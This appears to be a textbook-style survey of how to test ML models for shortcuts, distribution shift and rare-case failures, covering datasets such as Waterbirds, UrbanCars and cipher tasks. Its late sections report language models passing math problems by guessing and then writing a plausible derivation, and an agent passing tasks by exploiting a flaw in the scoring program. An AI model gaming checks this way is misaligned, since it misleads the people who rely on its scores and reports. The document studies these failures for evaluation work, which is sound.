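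They separated the two by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reason from the options alone, choose an answer, and then guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models found the right answer but guessed the wrong question. GPT-5 also judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, and its judgments agreed with human labels 82% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The figure for SocialIQA, a test about social situations, was 23%.

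The filter assumes that the model used its guessed question to choose an answer. The model could instead pick the odd one out and then invent a plausible question to fit it. If that question happened to match the real one, the filter would miss the item. Whether the model inferred the question or picked the odd one out, an item it can answer without seeing the question is a poor test of whether it understands the question.

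These tests also depend on what the models already know. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to find regularities peculiar to a single benchmark. For questions about images, the designer hides the images and splits the questions into, say, five parts. The designer trains a small model on the text and answers from four parts, then uses it to predict the answers in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every question from a model that was not trained on that question's answer.

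Suppose the answer to "How many chairs are there?" is 2 for most of a benchmark's photos. Nothing in particular would lead a large model tested without the photos to guess 2, but the small model can learn the pattern from the other four parts. The method produces a score for the whole benchmark and a bias score for each question, and the benchmark's designer decides how to handle questions with high bias scores.

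None of this shows that a model uses the shortcut when the evidence is available. The five-part method examines only the data, not the large model. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without images and 80% with them may rely on the text alone only when the images are missing.

Some *BenchMarker* results suggest that models often do use the question when they have it. Ten models received the complete questions from the study's 12 benchmarks. Their pooled accuracy was about 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them, and leaving out the shortcut items did not change how the models ranked. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they should have scored higher on those items. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the items with shortcuts may have been harder in other ways, which would hide the effect.

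A model that scores low without the evidence may still use a shortcut. Some models decline to answer when an image is missing, but could still rely on the text when the image is present. To measure that reliance, the tester has to swap the image for one that gives the same question a different answer, as in a contrast set.

### Adding and deleting the cue

Sometimes the cue is a separate object that the tester can insert. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton photos in the validation set (the photos used for testing) have one. When the researchers added a similar transparent watermark to every validation photo, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

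A falling score alone doesn't show that models associate watermarks with cartons, because a watermark also obscures the object behind it. The carton photos are better evidence, because the watermark obscured those too, yet ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points, and the average rise across models was 26.7 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation photos per category, so 40 points is 20 photos, but accuracy rose for every model in the comparison. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images rather than from ImageNet's labels, gained 12 to 16 points. One of its training collections also contains watermarked cartons.

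Pacemakers are a plausible shortcut for diagnosing heart disease from chest X-rays, since people with heart disease are more likely to have one. Comparing a classifier's accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers doesn't establish whether it relies on them, because the two groups differ in other ways. Editing an X-ray to add or remove a pacemaker avoids this problem but is difficult. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) built a method called FastDiME to do it, described in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

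Besides the classifier being tested, the method needs a trained diffusion model, which turns noisy images into clean ones, and a trained pacemaker detector. To delete a pacemaker, FastDiME adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, it adjusts the image so that the detector becomes less likely to find a pacemaker, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. Halfway through, it starts to mark the areas where the new image clearly differs from the original and keeps the original content everywhere else, which confines the edit to a small region. The same procedure can add a pacemaker if the adjustments make the detector more likely to find one.

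The tester then runs the classifier on both versions and records how much its predicted probability of disease changes. The tester doesn't need to know the diagnosis, because the test compares two outputs of the same classifier.

An earlier method, DiME, had to generate a complete clean image at every step to work out the next adjustment. FastDiME uses a quick estimate of the clean image instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photos from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

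To check whether the method detects reliance on a shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a known amount of bias. In the three training sets for enlarged hearts, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with the condition, respectively, had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so having a pacemaker did not predict the diagnosis. They did the same for three other cues. The table gives the average size of the change in predicted probability when FastDiME added or deleted the cue.

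| Task and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler in the photo | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age of a face, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grow with the bias in all four rows. But the predictions moved by 0.12 even for the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data, which should have relied little on pacemakers. These changes went in both directions, so their signed averages were only 0.01 to 0.02. The edits apparently disturbed the X-rays in ways that had little to do with pacemakers, which makes 0.12 a rough noise floor. For the classifier trained on the most biased data, by contrast, deleting a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26.

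In a separate check of image quality, the edits changed the pacemaker detector's output by 0.76 on average, but the drain detector's by only 0.22. The output of the classifier for collapsed lungs may therefore have changed less because the drains were still partly visible, so comparing the rows doesn't show that pacemakers are a stronger shortcut than chest drains.

Validity is a bigger problem with generated edits than with hand-made ones because the image generator can learn the same correlation as the classifier. If most patients with pacemakers have enlarged hearts, the generator might shrink the heart as it deletes the pacemaker, and the classifier would then be right to predict a lower probability of disease. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease and by confining the edit to a small region, but they acknowledge that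 some edits still change more than the cue.

### Reversing the association

Other cues have no clear boundary. A recording of the heart or brain carries traces of the equipment throughout the signal, so there is no single object to delete. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) first change how much each recording counts towards the score, without altering the recordings themselves.

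The models they study have two parts. A large pretrained encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers, and a small linear classifier makes the diagnosis from those numbers. They keep the encoder fixed and train two classifiers on its output. The exposed classifier learns from data in which the equipment correlates with the diagnosis. The control classifier learns from the same recordings, balanced to remove that correlation.

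Suppose most of the sick patients in the exposed classifier's training data were recorded on device A, and most of the healthy ones on device B. The test set has 400 recordings, 100 for each combination of device and diagnosis. The tester scores these recordings twice, with a different set of weights each time.

| Recordings | Share when aligned | Weight | Share when reversed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
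| Sick, device A | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Sick, device B | 10% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Healthy, device A | 10% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Healthy, device B | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.4 |

Each weight is the share the tester wants divided by the actual share, which is 25% in every row. In both versions, sick patients make up half of the weighted total, and so do recordings from device A. These shares, called marginals, stay fixed, so only the link between device and diagnosis changes.

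For each classifier, the tester calculates the drop

D = score when aligned − score when reversed

and then the excess drop of the exposed classifier:

G = D(exposed) − D(control)

Suppose the exposed classifier correctly classifies 90% of the recordings that fit the pattern in its training data and 60% of those that conflict with it. It scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% on aligned data and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% on reversed data, so D is 18 points. The control correctly classifies 80% and 75% of the same recordings, so it scores 79% and 76%, and its D is 3 points. Using the device would not have helped the control in training, so its small drop probably has another source. Perhaps the sick patients recorded on device A were easier to diagnose. Subtracting the control's D from the exposed classifier's D leaves G = 15 points.

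Mussabayeva and colleagues measure the score by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. They first tested the method on brain recordings in which they had created the correlation themselves. Each recording came in three versions that differed only in the reference used to measure the voltages, and one reference was paired with abnormal recordings in training. In one run, the exposed classifier's AUROC fell from 0.828 when aligned to 0.599 when reversed, while the control's stayed at 0.768, which gives a G of about 0.23.

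The effect also appears in single recordings. The exposed classifier gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the suspicious reference, and less than 20% with each of the other two. The control's estimates for the same three versions were between 31% and 36%.

The researchers then located the part of the encoder's output that varied with the reference and deleted it, without retraining the classifiers. G fell to about zero, and ordinary accuracy didn't drop. Deleting any of ten randomly chosen parts of the same size left G almost unchanged, so losing information alone doesn't explain the fall.

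The researchers compared real heart recordings from two devices. About 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, but only 29% of those from the other. G was 0.023 for the encoder ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small, another encoder. Deleting the device-related part cut ECGFounder's G by 91% and barely reduced its accuracy. For CLEF-Small, the deletion lowered AUROC by 0.039, nearly four times the loss the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The deleted part evidently also contained information about the disease.

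Researchers often check for this kind of shortcut by testing whether a separate classifier can identify the device from the encoder's output. The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's output than from CLEF-Small's, but the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied more on the device-related signal. Information can be present in a model without affecting its decisions.

A large G doesn't prove that the device itself is the cue. In the heart data, the device was also correlated with the year of the recording and the mix of patients, and a classifier that used only age, sex and year had a G of 0.061. The test set must also contain every combination of device and diagnosis, because reweighting can't make up for missing recordings. Anyone with suitable test data can calculate D for a finished model, but calculating G also requires training a control.

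### Shifts that leave the cue useful

Reversing the association is a much more severe test than many datasets with a distribution shift. In the bird example, one rule uses only the bird and is right 95% of the time. Another uses the background in the 40% of photos where the bird is unclear, so its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4p, where p is the share of photos with matching backgrounds. At p = 95%, as in training, it scores 98%. On a new dataset with p = 90%, it scores 96%, which is still better than the rule that uses only the bird. It does worse than that rule only when p is below 87.5%, and at p = 20% it scores 68%.

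A test at p = 90% therefore involves a real distribution shift, but models still score better by using the shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified. Models that exploit every correlation in the training data still do well on them, as Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains.

One warning sign is accuracy on the line, where models with higher i.i.d. scores also score higher on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in many of the image datasets used to test robustness, and argue that it makes those datasets unsuitable for detecting shortcuts. Some researchers instead took it as reassurance that models with higher i.i.d. scores are more robust. The pattern could also appear because none of the compared models relied on the cue, so it is a reason to inspect a benchmark but does not prove the benchmark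 useless.

Averaging over datasets can also hide a model's failure on one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) gives an example using images of digits whose color correlates with the label. The correlation was positive in two sets of images (+90% and +80%) and negative in a third (−90%). Standard methods did well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding a training set with a positive correlation (+70%) left a large gap between the worst and the typical result. Adding one with a negative correlation (−80%) nearly closed the gap, because what a model learns about color from that set also works at −90%. A model can therefore get a good worst-case score because its training data includes a similar reversal, rather than because it ignores color.

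### More than one shortcut

These tests each check for one suspected cue, but a model may use several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to classify a car as a city car or a country car. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with an object next to it. In training, 95% of the cars appear on a matching background and 95% with a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

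The table shows how accuracy changed when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer. The last three rows show results for a method that concentrates training on the group of images where the model does worst. This method needs labels for the cues to form the groups.

| Training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
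| Groups defined by background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Groups defined by object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Groups defined by both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With standard training, the drops from making only the background wrong and only the object wrong add up to 26.5 points, but making both wrong causes a drop of 69.2 points. When only the background is wrong, the model can still use the object to get the right answer, so the drop doesn't show much of its reliance on the background. A model that hardly uses the car may therefore show only a modest drop when a tester changes one cue.

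Reducing one shortcut also increased reliance on the other. When groups were defined by background, the accuracy drop for a wrong background shrank to 4.2 points, while the drop for a wrong object more than doubled. This makes sense because balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as good a predictor as before. Defining groups by both cues reduced both drops but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points.

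The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Retraining a model's last layer on repainted photos made the model a little less sensitive to texture, but the accuracy it gained on carton photos when a watermark was added rose from 30 to 36 points. Li, Evtimov and colleagues interpret this increase as more reliance on the watermark, but the test used 50 carton photos, so the increase amounts to three photos.

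One proposed method trains a separate final layer for each cue and combines the layers. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 5.9 points even when both cues were wrong. But the method works only for kinds of cue the developer already knows about, and a developer who has fixed one shortcut still needs to repeat the tests for the others.

### Invalid routes to correct answers

In current language models, the suspected shortcut is often a way of working rather than a feature of the input. Rewarding final answers does not discourage guessing when guessing works. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, study what they call solution hacking. A solution is hacked if the final answer is right but the model never properly established it, because it replaced an essential step with something like a guess, a numerical search or a formula recalled from memory. This is a looser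 sense of "shortcut", since a guess doesn't have to rely on a cue in the question.

A technique can be valid in one problem and a hack in another. Trying possible roots of an equation is fine if that is an accepted method and the model covers every possibility, but extending a pattern from three cases to all cases without a proof is a hack.

The boundary between a shortcut and a legitimate solution isn't always clear. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers in that area, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. They count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is correct. Whether the search was a shortcut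 depends entirely on what the problem's designer wanted to test.

They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution was hacked. The table gives results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Hacked share of correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
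|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overtake it when hacked answers are excluded. Hacking became more common as problems got harder. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

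Newer models usually hacked less than their predecessors, but Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. On a shared set of problems, the hacking rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

The reliability of these rates depends on the panel's accuracy, which Ren and colleagues checked by comparing its verdicts with expert labels on 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked and flagged 17% of those they considered valid. Because it flagged slightly fewer solutions overall than the experts did, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds.

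That doesn't follow for models that rarely hack. With those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true share was below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber misses. But it flagged only 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions, less than the 17% it should flag if all of them were valid, so the false alarm rate must vary. It was probably higher than usual among the 300, because the researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. The large differences between models are probably real, but the exact rates could be too high or too low.

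Ren and colleagues also instructed three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while answers that were both correct and not hacked fell from 34.7% to 31.3%.

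They conclude that the lost score mostly came from shortcuts. But by their figures, 3.4 of the 8.2 lost points came from answers that the panel would have accepted, so the instruction also discouraged some valid work. Because the panel sees only the written solution, it would also pass a model that guesses an answer and then writes a convincing derivation for it.

Agents that carry out long tasks raise the same scoring problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of counting attempts in which the model cheated.

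The way a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 45 honestly, fails 35, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 65% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 56% (45 out of 80) if the tester leaves those attempts out. The time horizon is therefore longer than these tasks under the first and third methods, and shorter under the second.

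Counting the 20 attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, and leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the rest. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the tester would have to fix the scoring program and rerun those tasks.

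## Tail stress: rare groups, rare facts and rare outputs

Tail stress tests a model on cases that are rare in the training data. It often requires no editing, because the tester can score the rare cases separately or collect more of them.

The rule that used only the background got all 500 conflicting bird photos wrong and still scored 95%, because an average counts each group in proportion to its size:

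average accuracy = Σ (share of group g) × (accuracy on group g)

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in the test set. The tester usually makes one group for each combination of label and cue. The bird photos form four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The rule that uses the background whenever the bird is unclear has an average accuracy of 98% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%. The rule that uses only the bird scores 95% on both measures, so a developer who selects by worst-group accuracy will choose it.

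Besides doing worse on rare groups, models do worse when a question concerns a fact that few training documents mention, or when the right answer is a string of words that people hardly ever write. A shortcut is not always the cause.

### Rare groups with labels

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against their usual background. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show waterbirds on land.

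With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test but only 60.0% in its worst group. It classified every training photo correctly, including the 56, so it had memorized many of the exceptions.

A random test set of 1,000 such photos would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird therefore appears on each background. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate the average.

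Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With E_g for the average over group g, the training procedure looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that their examples change the model more. It needs group labels only during training.

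Group DRO did not reliably help a network that could fit all its training data. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its training loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task was to recognize blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, for example with a strong penalty on large parameters. Group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Ordinary training with the same penalty averaged 95.7% overall but reached only 21.3% on its worst group, because fitting the common photos made the network worse on the rare ones.

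The table gives results after a wider search over training settings. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. In the last task, the model judges how two sentences relate, and words like "never" are a cue for contradiction.

| Task | Ordinary training | Extra weight on rare groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
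| Sentence pairs | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 28 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. On photos like the training data, it made about twice as many errors as ordinary training did. Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight worked nearly as well on the images but not on the sentence pairs, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group too much.

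The groups don't have to be exactly right. In another experiment with the faces, the suspected cue was gender, but Sagawa and colleagues gave the algorithm labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. A developer still has to suspect roughly the right cue and have labels for something related to it.

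### Rare groups that nobody has labeled

In medicine, a single label often covers several different conditions. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain such unrecognized subgroups. A model can fail on one of these subgroups without anyone noticing.

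A clear example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled the drains in the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger and could benefit most from a detector.

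The exact size of the gap is uncertain. If all three scores were calculated with the same comparison X-rays, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported overall AUROC doesn't match this, so the comparison X-rays or the case mix must have differed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups:

- Experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. They can miss a subgroup that nobody thought of.
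- An expert looks through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did. The expert may overlook a subgroup that appears in only a few errors.
- A clustering program sorts the test images by the model's internal representation of them, and the tester compares the error rates of the clusters. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method didn't separate the known subgroups well.

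The bone and joint X-rays also show that rarity alone doesn't determine how well a model does on a subgroup. Metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the model detected those cases better than average, with an AUROC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, and the AUROC was only 0.76. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the dataset's labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. A model can therefore do badly even on a common subgroup because of poor labels.

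Missing group labels remain a problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods like group DRO assume developers know or can approximate the groups, but recorded patient information doesn't always match the subgroups where models fail.

### Benchmarks that disagree about remedies

Even when groups are labeled, the best remedy depends on the benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined published scores for 22 training methods. A method that retrains only a network's last layer had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but was second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

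They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must agree most closely with others that pose a similar problem.

To judge how similar two benchmarks are, Bell and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)]

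Each probability is the one the model assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group. K is high when reweighting helps a lot, which suggests that the cue causes much of the difficulty. It was 2.39 for the celebrity faces and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The best method reached only about 38% worst-group accuracy on NICO++, so its worst group is very hard for these models, but apparently not mainly because of the cue. This may explain why a remedy that works well on Waterbirds can do badly on NICO++.

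Bell and colleagues recommend that developers ignore benchmarks that fail the requirements. For a new dataset, they recommend calculating its K and using the method that did best on the remaining benchmark with the closest K. This approach gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets.

The evidence for this advice is modest. On Dollar Street, a set of household photos from around the world, the gain over averaging all the benchmarks was only 0.6 points. On another dataset, the recommended method scored 72.3%, while the one with the best average over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. One of the five successes was on Waterbirds, where the closest benchmark was a near copy that Bell and colleagues had made. K also requires group labels, so it doesn't help with hidden subgroups.

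### Rare facts

For language models, a fact is rare if few training documents contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

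The counts of relevant documents are rough. In a sample of 300 questions, each paired with one document, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Accuracy still rose steeply with the count. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

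The models had trouble with rare facts because they had not learned them, not because the questions were harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions from a second dataset with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did language models that received a paragraph containing the answer.

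Kandpal and colleagues also tested causation directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained a second copy after removing the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model had already done poorly.

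The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The shorter training could explain a small part of the loss, but not why the loss was so much larger for questions with many documents.

Thin coverage can cause this kind of failure without any shortcut. A model can miss a fact that it saw only twice, even when no misleading cue is present, because the training data contain too few examples for it to learn from.

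Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Both figures are very long extrapolations from models with at most 1.76 × 10¹¹ parameters.

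Retrieval was more promising. When a search program added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. The search program was a little worse at finding text about rare facts.

BLOOM dates from 2022, and these scores don't describe the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable and can often search the web. Developers rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so it is hard to say how much the dependence on document counts has weakened. Kandpal and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-3 and estimated its counts from a public collection of web pages. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still treat rare knowledge as an open problem and argue that current evaluation practices obscure failures on it.

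### Rare outputs

A model that can do a task may also fail at it when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Decoding requires the same steps whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

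To build the test, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two altered versions of each:

| Version | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Original sentence | "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" |
| Less likely | Replace some words with improbable ones of the same length | "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" |
| Unlikely | Shuffle the words of the second version, except the first and last | "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" |

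The versions are about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. An inability to spell doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message can produce a given ciphertext, so for a perfect decoder P(input | output) is zero for every other message, and P(output) makes no difference. A language model's estimate of P(input | output) is imperfect, so several messages remain possible. Suppose the encoded letters favor the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 50 times more common in that position. The model will then rate the wrong word 5 times as likely as the right one. In one real case, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

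The plausibility of the text therefore works as a cue, and usually a good one, because most text that people write is plausible.

Models also do worse on rare tasks. A cipher that shifts each letter by 2 places is no more complex than one that shifts each letter by 13, but it appears about 60 times less often on the internet, and GPT-4 was much worse at decoding it. Given a coded version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it", GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

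McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks, but its scores were so high that they might have hidden a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In one, the model had to sort words that all began with "i", and it did much better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

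Token counts can also reveal a difference between common and rare tasks when accuracy on both is near 100%. The model almost never made a mistake when forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

Reasoning models released in early 2025 still had trouble with improbable text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, failed on ciphers whose messages were random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded one such message correctly, but repeatedly questioned the answer because it "does not make sense in English". McCoy and colleagues predicted this effect, but a single example is weak evidence, and nonsense words may be harder for other reasons, such as splitting into more tokens. In *CipherBank* (2025), models including DeepSeek-R1 often made mistakes when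 decoding names with certain ciphers. This fits the same explanation, since names are hard to guess from context, but it is not a controlled test.

None of these results covers the strongest models of 2026. A model that can run code may avoid the problem on ciphers by writing a short decoding program, so researchers testing for the effect should report whether the model could run code.

### How many cases a tail test needs

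Rare cases are also scarce in test sets, which makes their scores imprecise. A standard 95% interval for a success rate is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. If a model gets 32 of 40 cases right, its observed accuracy is 80%, but the interval runs from about 65% to 90%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test of a hip-fracture detector included 38 subtle fractures. The model found 90% of them, with an interval of about 76% to 96%.

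To estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 250 cases from the group. If the group is as rare as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, a random test set would need about 21,000 photos to include that many. Collecting rare cases deliberately usually takes much less work.

Worst-group accuracy is also usually too low when there are many small groups, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the tester has 40 cases from each. The lowest-scoring group will average about 80%, purely by chance. The tester can check for this by scoring the model on new cases from that group.

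A tester may never see a very rare failure. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 3,000, it could still be about 0.1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a model would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million by the same standard would take about three million trials without a failure.

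### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A tester can measure how likely a model is to produce a rare failure without waiting for one to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. If that behavior is a specific output, a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens, without sampling the output.

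The next step is to measure how quickly the number of queries falls as the elicitation probability rises. Suppose that, among 10,000 test queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, 10 are above one in 100,000, and one is above one in 10,000. Running each query once would almost certainly show no failures. But each time the threshold rises tenfold, the number of queries above it falls tenfold. If that pattern continues, 10 million queries should include about one with a probability above one in 10, and the behavior would probably appear at least once in a deployment of that size.

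*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* makes this kind of forecast by fitting an extreme-value distribution, a statistical model for the largest values in a sample, to the elicitation probabilities. The same idea applies to predicting the largest flood in 100 years from 20 years of river levels.

The forecast can fail if the pattern changes beyond the observed range. For example, test queries written only in English may not reveal the behavior if it occurs mainly in response to another language. The method was designed for changes in the number of queries, not their kind. Real users may put a model to new uses, and attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. The tester could also search for queries that produce the behavior, but the failures found this way may not resemble those in ordinary use.

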